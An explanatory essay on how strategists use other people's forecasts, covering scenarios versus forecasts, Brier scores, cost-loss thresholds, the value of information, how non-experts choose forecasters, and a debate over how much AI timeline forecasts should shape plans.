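# Using other people's forecasts in strategy: when it is sound and when it fails

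## What is an external forecast, and how does a strategy use one?

An external forecast is a forecast that comes from outside the organisation acting on it. A finance ministry uses one when it bases its budget on the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, as does a farmer who checks the chance of rain before cutting hay. Anyone who bases a decision on a forecast is a forecast user, whoever made the forecast. A retailer that uses its own model's forecast of next month's sales is therefore also a forecast user, but its forecast is internal.

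Users of external forecasts, unlike forecasters, have to decide how far to believe someone else's number and whether to change it before they act. They see the number and perhaps a short rationale, but often not the data or judgment behind it, and the forecaster usually had no particular user in mind.

### Forecasts, decisions and strategies

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and distinguishes it from goals, which are what someone would like to happen. Businesses often confuse the two. If a manager enters a sales target as a forecast, a warehouse that relies on it will order stock for the sales the manager wants instead of the sales that are likely.

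A decision is a choice about what to do now. It depends on some view of the future, but also on things that no forecast contains, such as the available options and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The severity of those mistakes determines the action threshold, which is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Two people given the same 30% chance of rain can therefore rightly make different decisions.

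A strategy is a connected set of decisions over time. Van den Steen (2013) defined it more narrowly in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, as the smallest set of core choices that optimally guides the other choices. On his account, the intended course of action can adapt to events, so a strategy doesn't have to fix every later step in advance.

Suppose a hospital group is planning for the next three winters, and a forecaster gives a 70% chance that this winter's flu admissions will exceed last winter's peak. Opening an extra ward in November would be a decision, but choosing between permanent and agency nurses to cover winter surges is closer to strategy, because recruitment and training follow from that choice and the group cannot easily reverse it.

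The group can use the forecast at more than one point in this strategy. The forecast is relevant to the staffing choice, although the group needs forecasts for three winters to make that choice and has only one. It can also serve later as a trigger, if the group decides in advance to open the ward when the October forecast passes a certain level. A revised forecast can then change what the group does without changing its strategy. Other parts of the plan may not depend on the forecast. If permanent nurses are cheaper at every plausible level of admissions, the group can hire them regardless of the forecast.

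A forecast also doesn't explain the event it predicts. The probability that COVID-19 cases will pass some number by March gives an official no idea how the virus spreads or what would slow it. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay from the American think tank IFP, quotes the forecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to the pandemic. Story recalled Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, saying that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative accounts of what was going on, which helped officials think through their options. This is a secondhand account of one adviser's view.

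### The main kinds of external forecast

- Official projections come from governments, central banks and international bodies, usually on a fixed calendar. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* is a standard example.
- Surveys of professionals collect forecasts from people who forecast for a living and publish the average, often under the name "consensus". The Blue Chip surveys do this for the American economy. Some expert surveys run in rounds: in the Delphi method, which Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe, a facilitator collects anonymous answers, shows the experts a summary, and lets them revise.
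- Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents amounts to a forecast of roughly 70%.
- Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public post probabilities and the site scores them afterwards. Metaculus is one. Another is GJ Open, where the consensus on display is the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, according to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023).
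- Superforecaster panels pool the judgments of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments. The idea took off after a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began around 2010.
- Published models turn data and assumptions into forecasts by explicit calculation. Weather models are the familiar case. During the COVID-19 pandemic many teams published models of future deaths.
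- AI forecasting systems take a question and return a probability, typically by means of a language model. In March 2023 IFP cited research from the year before that put such models far below human forecasters but improving fairly fast. That evidence is too old to guide anyone choosing a system now.

The types of external forecast overlap. Domain experts trade in prediction markets, good forecasters consult statistical models, and modellers use human judgment to set their starting assumptions. Two external forecasts that agree may therefore rest on the same work.

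### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A scenario is a description of a possible future under stated assumptions, with no claim that it is the likely one. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, says that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, and that their purpose is to show what various developments and actions would imply. Petropoulos and colleagues, however, describe scenarios as narratives about conceivable futures "that are likely to occur", which makes scenarios harder to distinguish from forecasts. The IPCC's stricter sense is safer for users, as American bank supervision shows.

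Each year the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to 10% in the third quarter of 2027, share prices fall by about 58% and house prices by 30%. In its February announcement, the Federal Reserve (2026) warned readers not to take these figures as predictions. According to its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, it generally makes the severe scenario harsher when the economy is expanding or asset values have risen, partly to avoid amplifying the economic cycle. Anyone who used the unemployment figure as a forecast would therefore tend to get a more pessimistic number because the economy was doing well.

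The baseline scenario in the same document is much easier to mistake for a forecast, because much of it resembles real forecasts. Its paths for American economic activity, inflation and interest rates are similar to the Blue Chip consensus, and its international figures are similar to those of Blue Chip and the International Monetary Fund. Unemployment stays at 4.6% for the first three quarters of 2026 and falls gradually to 4.2% by early 2029. But the Federal Reserve states that the baseline is not its own forecast, so it would be wrong to write that the Fed expects 4.2%.

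A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. For example, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, but the estimate doesn't include the probability of that recession. GJ Open asks some conditional questions, and if the condition is never met, it voids the question and scores nobody.

Experiments suggest that reading scenarios influences people's forecasts. In one that Petropoulos and colleagues summarise, participants forecast demand for mobile phones from past data and a model's predictions. Those who also read an optimistic scenario adjusted the model's forecasts by more and became more confident in their own, while those who read a pessimistic one cut their predictions the most. In another experiment, scenarios made forecasts less accurate and moved production orders further from the optimum. Participants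 in this kind of study still report liking scenarios. It is unclear how far these results apply to boardrooms, but a planning team that wants both a scenario and a forecast has some reason to get the forecast first.

### Base rates, calibration and discrimination

Many external forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right. If the hospital group's admissions stay low this winter, the forecaster may still have judged the odds well. To check the forecaster's judgment, the group has to compare a series of forecasts with what happened.

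Judging forecasts requires something to compare them with, usually the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If flu admissions exceeded the previous winter's peak in 8 of the last 20 winters, the base rate is 40%. Meteorologists call the base rate the climatological frequency.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, treat the two as separate attributes of performance, and a forecaster can easily have one without the other. Calibration alone is therefore a limited test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days,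 a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for an outdoor fair. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note more generally that climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability widely.

The opposite case is a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. These forecasts have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, and a user who noticed the pattern could convert them into excellent forecasts. Real cases are milder. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but didn't match it closely enough.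 He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

### The Brier score

Brier's paper is better known for a way of putting calibration and discrimination into a single number. For a yes-or-no event, write 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the stated probability, and square the result. A 70% forecast scores

- (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and
- (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

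The Brier score is the average of these squared gaps over all the forecasts, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Published scores do not all use this scale. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. GJ Open does the same, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there. Petropoulos and colleagues put a minus sign in front, which makes higher scores better. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score instead.

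In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave the chance of rain on ten occasions, three of them rainy, and scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the latter scale, forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, but that rate was known only afterward. Using a long-run rate of 20% instead would have scored 0.22. The difference between 0.095 and 0.21 measures how much the forecaster gained by distinguishing days when rain was more likely from days when it was less likely. However, ten forecasts are far too few to establish skill, and scores from different sets of events are not directly comparable because some events are harder to predict than others.

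The Brier score also has a property that matters to anyone relying on other people's numbers. It is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by stating their real belief. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's announcement, q, does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² falls to its minimum of zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and announces 70% expects a score of 0.21. Announcing 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

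If the score were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, it would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 from forecasting 70%, but a better score of 0.30 from forecasting 100%. Petropoulos and colleagues note that this linear score is still commonly used.

### Adopting, adjusting and building

A user who has found a forecast can adopt it, adjust it or build their own, and people often describe all three as "using" it. Adopting means taking the number as published. Adjusting means starting from that number and changing it. Building means producing a new forecast from data, a model or judgment.

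The Federal Reserve Board has used all of these methods to construct its stress-test scenarios, although the scenarios are not forecasts. It comes close to adopting the Blue Chip consensus in the 2026 baseline for American economic activity, inflation and interest rates. It builds the paths for other variables with its own model. In earlier years it used expert judgment to adjust the output of a similar model to suit the scenario's narrative, although that output was the Board's own.

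Deference means accepting someone's judgment because of who they are, without assessing all the reasons for it. A user can adopt a forecast unchanged without deferring to the forecaster, by working through the reasoning and finding it sound.

Adjustment is the practice that most often goes unreported. A company that takes a published growth forecast of 2% and plans on 2.5% may still attribute the figure to the forecaster. But the forecaster's track record comes from unadjusted numbers, so it is not evidence for the extra half point. The change may be an improvement if the company knows something the forecaster did not, but it may count the same news twice if the forecaster had already allowed for it. Petropoulos and colleagues list double counting, optimism and political interference among the ways adjustments do damage, and report that asking people to write down their reasons reduces unnecessary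 changes. A written reason also lets the user check later whether the adjustment helped.

A user who builds their own forecast may still rely on external ones. If the hospital group models its own admissions, it will probably use somebody else's forecast of national flu levels as an input. The group has then built the admissions forecast and adopted the flu forecast, and either could be wrong.

One view is that good strategic decisions depend mainly on choosing well among other people's forecasts. The opposing view is that strategists also need forecasting skill themselves, both to choose a forecast and to apply it.

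## Why might choosing good forecasts be enough?

The view that a strategist mainly needs to choose well among other people's forecasts depends on four premises:

1. Specialist forecasters have more time, data and practice than the people who use their forecasts.
2. Their forecasts are cheap or free.
3. A user can tell which forecasts are better.
4. Most decisions turn on whether a probability crosses a threshold, so small gains in accuracy change nothing.

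If all of these conditions hold, a strategist who spends a month refining a forecast has probably wasted that time. It would have been better spent working on the options, for instance by finding a cheaper way to protect against the event.

Fields differ in whether specialists know more, whether they charge little and whether users can tell good forecasts from bad. Weather is probably the best case for the argument. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce frost serves as the probability of frost. Farmers could not run such a model themselves. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, estimate that the potential economic value of these forecasts doubled in 15 years. Elsewhere the specialists' advantage is less obvious. For example, a company may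 know more than any outsider about whether its largest customer will renew a contract.

The premise about thresholds is partly mathematical, because a forecast can improve the result only by changing what the user does. But the claim of "most" is empirical, and whether it is true depends on how close real decisions are to their thresholds.

### The cost-loss rule

The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and held that they gain value by influencing decisions. Meteorologists have a simple model of how that happens, which Richardson traces to the early twentieth century in *Predictability and economic value*.

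In this model a user faces a possible bad event, such as ice on a road. Taking precautions costs C, whether or not the event happens, and prevents all the damage. Without precautions the user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of the event is p, then

- acting costs C, and
- not acting costs pL on average.

Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, so the action threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson collects a few estimates of this ratio from real trades: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft. All are far below 50%, so these users should often take precautions against events that will probably not happen.

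The rule assumes the forecast is calibrated. If events that a forecaster puts at 30% happen only 10% of the time, a road authority with a threshold of 12.5% will send out its gritters too often. Richardson notes that adjusting the probability scale, as Brier advised, generally corrects this.

Two of the model's other assumptions are easy to relax. If precautions prevent only part of the damage, the threshold rises to the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. Risk aversion lowers the threshold, so a user who could not survive the loss has reason to pay for protection even when the probability is below C/L.

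The cost-loss rule is part of the case for external forecasts, because it doesn't require the forecaster to know anything about the user. One calibrated probability can serve both an orchard owner who acts at 3% and a road authority that acts at 12.5%. A yes-or-no forecast can't do this, because it has somebody's threshold built in. Richardson compared the two kinds on five-day forecasts of rain across the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. With yes-or-no forecasts, users whose cost-loss ratio was about 0.3 obtained up to 40% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have brought, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing over knowing the base rate. Probabilities did better for every user and helped users across a much wider range of ratios.

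### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a company owns a riverside warehouse. Temporary flood defences for the coming season would cost €2 million and prevent a €10 million loss if the river floods, so the company's threshold for buying them is a 20% chance of a flood. A public forecast puts the chance at 35%. On that forecast, the company should buy the defences, because the expected loss without them is €3.5 million.

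The company could also pay for an in-house study before it decides. The value of information is how much learning something before deciding is expected to improve the result. Here, it is the expected cost without the study minus the expected cost with it.

Suppose the study would move the company's estimate to either 45% or 25%, with equal chances. The possible results have to average 35%, because if the company expected the study to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. The company would spend €2 million to protect the warehouse at either estimate, so the study is worth nothing, even though it would make the forecast more accurate.

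A more informative study might move the estimate to 60% or 10%, again with equal chances. At 60% the company protects the warehouse and spends €2 million. At 10% it leaves the warehouse unprotected and expects to lose €1 million. The average expected cost is €1.5 million, €0.5 million less than before, so the company should pay at most €0.5 million for the study. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only €1.3 million, because the company would buy defences only in the 35% of cases where a flood was coming, at an expected cost of €0.7 million.

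The value of the weaker study depends on where the public forecast starts. In the table, the warehouse is the same and the study can move the estimate up or down by 10 points.

| Public forecast | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do not protect | 0 |
| 15% | Do not protect | €0.25 million |
| 20% | Either | €0.5 million |
| 25% | Protect | €0.25 million |
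| 30% | Protect | 0 |
| 35% | Protect | 0 |

There is a short formula behind these numbers. Write t for the threshold and d for the size of the shift, up or down with equal chances. If d is larger than the gap between p and t, the study is worth

L × (d − |p − t|) / 2,

and otherwise it is worth nothing.

The public forecast might also be wrong. If the best available evidence supported 25%, the company would still be right to protect. If it supported 18%, protecting would be a mistake with an expected cost of €0.2 million, since the company would spend €2 million to avoid an expected loss of €1.8 million. At 5%, the same mistake would cost €1.5 million. Borrowing a forecast is therefore safest when the number is far from the threshold compared with the forecaster's usual errors. The case for borrowing is weakest near the threshold, where a modest error can reverse the choice and a modest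 study can pay for itself.

All of this requires the company to know its threshold. If the defences would prevent only €6 million of the €10 million loss, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%, which makes the 35% forecast a close call. The weaker study, which was worth nothing at the 20% threshold, is then worth €0.25 million, even though the river and the forecast are the same.

### How small gains can still matter

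*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) studies the same problem in more general terms and proves that information has value only if it could make a currently best choice no longer best. For any starting belief, the user's current choice remains best over some range of beliefs, and information that always leaves the user inside this range is worthless. For the warehouse, the range is 20% to 100%.

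A modest in-house forecasting effort may therefore be a worse buy than either a serious study or no study at all. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that this implies increasing returns over some range if the information is useful at all. In the warehouse example, a study that shifts the estimate by 10 points is worth nothing, while one that shifts it by 25 points is worth €0.5 million.

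However, the premise that small gains in accuracy change nothing holds only for refinements that nudge the estimate, not for a cheap inquiry with a small chance of settling the matter. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that even a tiny amount of information has positive value when it is of the kind best suited to the decision. Suppose the company can telephone the operator of a dam upstream, and there is a 4% chance that the answer rules out a flood. Otherwise the estimate rises slightly, to about 36.5%, and the company still spends €2 million. A 4% chance of saving that money makes the call worth up to €80,000, even though the call shifts the estimate by less than 3 points on average, whereas the worthless study shifted it by 10.

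Many decisions also involve choosing an amount. De Lara and Gossner consider someone deciding whether to insure a possession, and for how much, when the insurer charges a fixed fee plus a price for each unit of cover. Below a certain probability of loss the customer buys no insurance, and above it the customer buys more cover as the probability rises. Suppose the customer then learns that the true probability is slightly higher or lower than they thought. This information is worth nothing to a customer well below the threshold. To a customer exactly at the threshold, its value is proportional to the size of the shift. A customer who already has insurance will adjust the cover, and the value is proportional to the square of the shift, so a refinement one tenth as large is worth about one hundredth as much. For such decisions the threshold premise is strictly false, but the practical advice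 based on it mostly still holds.

The premise is less likely to hold for a strategy, because a strategy contains many decisions. Suppose the company could also spend €3 million to move stock out of a second building and avert a separate €10 million loss from the same flood. The threshold for that decision is 30%. The study that could move the estimate to 45% or 25% is still worthless for the first warehouse, but it is worth €0.25 million for the second. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) discusses this idea in general form. The more decisions that depend on one forecast, the greater the chance that the forecast is close to the threshold for at least one of them.

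Low thresholds also cause problems. An orchard owner who acts when the chance of frost reaches 3% has to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, and most accuracy reports make that difference look trivial. In an idealised calculation, Richardson examined how forecasts improve as a weather centre adds more runs of its model. The Brier score improved little beyond 30 to 50 runs, but users with low thresholds could potentially benefit from several hundred when the event was rare.

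The same problem affects the premise that users can tell which forecasts are better. The Brier skill score, a common measure, is how far a forecaster's Brier score improves on always forecasting the base rate. Murphy showed in 1966 that it equals the average value of the forecasts to a set of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The few known ratios suggest that real users are not spread evenly. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, Richardson found a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet the users who gained most obtained about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Anyone who chose a supplier by that score alone might have rejected a very useful service.

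Users may also misjudge a forecast they have used for years. *What is the true value of forecasts?* replaces the ideal user of the cost-loss model with one who learns from experience whether to rely on a forecast. These users get less value from the forecast than the standard model predicts. The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill. This result comes from a psychological model, so it doesn't measure how much real users lose, but it suggests the premise is weakest when a forecast is neither excellent nor obviously poor.

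### Is a strategy that needs an exact date too fragile?

The threshold argument takes the user's decision as given. In a bolder version, people choose strategies for which the forecast hardly matters. Elmore (2025) argues for this in *Enough about AI timelines*, where the forecasts are of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. She argues that a plan that has to change with every small update to the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. In her experience, people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 to look for faster but worse ones, because they treat the median forecast date as a deadline after which nothing counts.

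She accepts that a careful estimate can inform someone's own work and help persuade others, but she objects to constant updating and to the attention it takes away from action.

How widely this argument applies depends on how much benefit a robust plan gives up. Suppose a campaign has three possible plans. The first is robust and yields 6 units of benefit whenever the technology arrives. The second yields 10 if it arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, and the third does the reverse. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the robust plan is best, since each of the others yields 5 on average. It is still best if news raises the chance of early arrival to 55%. At 80%, however, the second plan yields 8 on average, and the campaign should switch to it. If the robust plan yielded 9, it would be best anywhere between 10% and 90%. So a robust plan also has thresholds beyond which the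 campaign should switch, and they are far apart only if it is nearly as good as the plans tailored to each date.

Several people who replied to Elmore accepted her point about small updates. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice on AI, agreed that nobody should revise their plans from month to month, but thought the large shift between 2022 and 2024 towards earlier dates gave many people reason to reconsider theirs. David Manheim wrote that if policymakers face 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival, the difference between five and seven years doesn't change which policies they need, although he granted that the politics would differ.

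Other replies listed choices that do depend on timing. One commenter, tlevin, wrote that the date affects whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions about AI, and so which politicians a campaign should try to reach. It also affects whether someone has time for several years of graduate school, and whether philanthropists should spend their money now or keep it. Another commenter, OscarD, gave the example of someone who plans to specialise in influencing one American party. That person has more reason to choose the Republicans if transformative AI is likely to arrive before January 2029, when the present administration's term ends. The decision still depends on a threshold, because what matters is the probability of arrival before a fixed deadline rather than the exact year. Moving a forecast from one distant year to the next will barely change that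 probability, but moving it from well after the deadline to just before it may reverse the choice.

Elmore agreed that planning an individual career is one of the better reasons to consult timelines. But she thought people overreact to timelines even then, for example by ruling out a PhD as though a student could achieve nothing before graduating.

The sharpest disagreement was over Elmore's own example of a robust plan, the campaign for a pause. David Kristoffersson raised a view he attributed to the researcher Carl Shulman, that campaigning for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving very quickly and a pause would matter most. On that view, the campaign depends heavily on timing. Elmore replied that political influence grows with use, so there is no need to save it for the right moment. Another commenter supported her, claiming that American presidents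 find it easier to pass laws after they have passed some. But that evidence is about politicians who got what they asked for, and a campaign that demands a pause early may well not get it.

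## What forecasting skill does the user still need?

People who argue for relying on others' forecasts assume that a user can tell which ones are better. Sceptics reply that telling them apart is itself a kind of forecasting. Anyone who prefers one bank's inflation forecast to another's is predicting that it will be more accurate, and a user who knows little about inflation seems badly placed to predict that. The user could ask an adviser which bank to believe, but choosing an adviser raises the same problem.

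Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this regress to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

### Choosing a source without being an expert

It is hard to defer to experts on AI timelines without judging which ones to trust, because they disagree. People who adopt the superforecasters' view give the most weight to calibration and a track record, while those who follow the heads of AI companies give the most weight to inside information. Taking the median answer from a survey of machine-learning professors means trusting technical knowledge, even that of professors who have given the date little thought. There is no neutral way to defer, since even picking a forecaster at random requires deciding which forecasters to include.

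In Lewis and Habryka's *Trusting experts*, Gregory Lewis, a strong advocate of deference, argues that people should always move their own view towards an idealised expert consensus. But even his method takes judgment, because it starts with weighing different classes of expert and working out which are more relevant.

The user doesn't necessarily need to be good at forecasting. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to judge experts: the arguments that rival experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias, and their past record. He thinks the record may be the best evidence. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to look up and check. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly,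 a novice can conclude that this person has some expertise, without learning any astronomy.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's, but argues that the criteria only extend trust that people already have. For example, agreement among scientists is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently, but judging whether they rely on each other too much takes detailed knowledge of their field. Judging the arguments is no safer, since a well-prepared industry advocate can outshine a genuine expert in debate. People who start out trusting the wrong sources may therefore apply the criteria carefully and end up trusting more wrong sources.

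Levy's objection seems strongest where nobody can check the answers. It is weaker against a long record of rain forecasts, because the user can see whether it rained. Levy grants in a footnote that judging between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the judge can build on what the experts agree about. For example, two economists who disagree about the chance of a recession may agree that it depends on whether banks cut their lending. A user who couldn't have made either forecast can still look up whether banks are cutting their lending.

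### Letting the record choose

Sometimes the user can avoid choosing a forecaster at all. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, applies a family of methods from machine learning to Goldman's problem. In one of them, the user gives each forecaster a weight of

e^(−ηL),

where L is the forecaster's total past loss on some scoring rule and η controls how quickly the weight falls as losses build up. The user then takes the weighted average of the forecasts. Suppose η is 1, and one forecaster has a total loss of 1 and another a total loss of 3. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.05, so the more accurate forecaster gets 88% of the total weight. If that forecaster now says 70% and the other says 20%, the user's forecast is 64%.

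This method requires no knowledge of the subject, yet it does almost as well as the best forecaster in the pool. With M forecasters and T questions, the user's average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T), provided the scoring rule caps the loss on any single question. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even the least favorable. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the bound, while going from 10 forecasters to 100 raises it by only about 40%.

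The method stops the regress only if the questions come in a series and the user sees every forecast beforehand and learns every outcome afterwards. A retailer that buys weekly demand forecasts meets these conditions, but someone choosing among AI timelines does not, because a given level of capability arrives only once. The guarantee is also relative to the forecasters in the pool, so if all of them are poor, the user's forecast may be poor too.

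The regress argument limits the claim that choosing forecasters well is enough. A user who can check a long series of their forecasts against outcomes needs hardly any knowledge of the subject. If there is no such record, the user has to judge the forecasters' reasoning, which is hard to do without some understanding of the subject.

### Knowing a source's habits

A user who has chosen a source still has to interpret its forecasts. Suppose a manufacturer buys a forecast of unusually high demand from a service it has not used before. The forecast could reflect strong evidence or the service's tendency to forecast high demand.

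Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Forecasts*, build a mathematical model of this situation. Each forecast in the model is a weighted average of fresh evidence and a fixed tilt, which customers don't know at first. A forecast's value is the reduction in a customer's expected squared error. When evidence and tilt have equal weight, and the evidence is as noisy as demand itself, the forecast removes

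1 / (2 + 1/x)

of the error, where x is the precision of the customer's knowledge of the tilt (one divided by the variance).

In their numerical example, new customers have an x of 0.1, and the forecast removes about 8% of their error. One earlier forecast from the same method raises x to 0.6 and the share removed to 27%. A customer who knew the tilt exactly would remove 50%. The forecaster's evidence is equally good in all three cases, and only the customer's ability to correct for the source differs. A customer may do this by learning that the numbers run high and subtracting accordingly, which doesn't require trusting the forecaster more.

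But an independent assessor could also measure the tilt and publish it, so that every customer could correct for it. Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov find that a seller may decline to pay for such an assessment even when its combined value to the seller and customers exceeds its cost. In one version of their example, the seller would pay at most about two-thirds of that combined value.

The model is theoretical, and the paper offers no evidence that any real industry works this way. In the model, a seller may gather less evidence for its first forecast so that customers learn its method faster, but this result depends on a special assumption about how the method combines evidence and tilt. The benefit of knowing the tilt is more general, because it also appears when the tilt is simply added to every forecast. This benefit gives users a reason to stay with a source long enough to learn its tilt, or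 to find someone who already knows it.

### Knowing when news should change the number

A forecast can also go out of date without the user noticing. Suppose the hospital group from earlier has an October forecast of a 70% chance that flu admissions will exceed last winter's peak, and it plans to open an extra ward if the chance reaches 75%. Two weeks later, researchers report that this year's vaccine is a poor match for the virus. Suppose such a report is twice as likely before a bad winter as before a mild one.

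The group can't tell from the number alone whether the forecaster had already allowed for a poor match. If the forecaster hadn't expected one, the odds should rise from 70:30 to 140:30, which is about 82%, and the group should open the ward. If the forecaster had already allowed for it, the chance is still 70%, and the ward should stay closed.

The usual reply is that users can rely on the forecaster's reasons as well as the numbers. The forecaster might publish the assumption about the vaccine, answer questions about it by phone, or issue a revised forecast the following week. Following an explanation is much easier than producing one. Elmore's advice to choose plans that don't depend on each update would save the group this work, but only if it has such a plan and the plan costs little.

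Sometimes, however, the user gets news before the forecasters do. If the group's own nurses start calling in sick in unusual numbers, outside forecasters may not hear of it for weeks. Someone in the group then has to judge how much more likely the absences make a bad winter. That takes some skill in updating a probability, but far less than making the original forecast did.

### Whose judgment carries over?

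Users often choose a source because it succeeded at something else. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposed, half as a joke, finding the economists who had believed, when the view was unpopular, that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, and investing in whatever they recommended. The serious idea was that sorting true claims from false ones may be a general ability, in which case people who did it well in archaeology should also do it well in economics.

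In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda doubts that research skill carries over so easily to strategic judgment. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the internal workings of AI models, and says that audiences take his answers on the future of AI too seriously because they think well of his research. He considers a good research record only weak evidence of good strategic judgment, although later in the essay he calls it moderate evidence.

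His main reason is that an experiment can show a researcher within days that an idea was wrong, while someone with a mistaken view of the long-term future may never see evidence strong enough to correct it. A person can therefore be excellent at research and poor at strategy without realizing it. Strategy also draws on knowledge that researchers may lack, such as how governments are likely to respond to AI and which companies can afford to build it.

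This counts against adopting a timeline because its author has written impressive papers, and equally against users trusting their own judgment. A chief executive who built a successful company has had years of feedback on products and prices, but almost none on forecasts ten years ahead. Nanda advises learning many people's views well enough to argue for them, then forming an overall view from them. He thinks forming an independent view can be valuable but is "somewhat overrated".

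So his argument supports looking for sources with evidence of skill at the particular kind of judgment strategists need. It doesn't show that strategists should make their own forecasts. He reasons from experience in one young field and doesn't compare researchers' forecasts with anyone else's, so how far skill carries over is still unknown.

### Someone has to choose the questions

A forecaster may have earned an excellent Brier score on questions that don't matter to the user. Someone has to decide what to ask before a strategist can look for a good forecast, and making that decision often requires a rough forecast.

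Suppose a shipping firm can pay for one study, on either a possible dock strike or a possible new fuel tax. The firm roughly guesses that a strike has a 50% chance, and it would reroute its ships at anything above 20%. A study that could move that estimate by 10 points either way would be worthless, because the firm would reroute regardless. The tax would cost the firm €4 million unless it acts first. The firm roughly guesses that the tax has a 25% chance, and it would act at anything above 20%, so a study that could move the estimate by 10 points either way is worth €100,000. If the firm should have guessed 45% for the tax, that study would be worthless too.

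The firm can borrow some of its questions from trade bodies, which publish lists of risks, and from forecasting platforms, which post thousands of questions. But someone who knows the business has to supply the firm's thresholds and the options that only the firm knows about.

This weakens the claim that good decisions depend mainly on choosing well among forecasts. A firm that chose the best available forecast of the strike would have gained nothing from it. But most of the missing skill is in noticing options and working out what each outcome would cost, not in forecasting. The firm's guesses only need to be good enough to show which decisions are close.

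### Forecasting the effects of one's own choices

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes the point that every strategy is itself a claim about the future. A retailer that plans to close a third of its shops is betting on how many of their customers will move to its website. It can get a forecast of consumer spending from many places, but probably no published forecast covers the closures, because outsiders don't know that it is considering them.

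In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose a way to measure this kind of skill in political leaders. They define relative foresight as a decision-maker's ability to anticipate the consequences of their choices, compared with other people who had similar information. Because Brier scores on different questions aren't comparable, they compare each leader's score with the average for people judging the same question and measure the difference in standard deviations.

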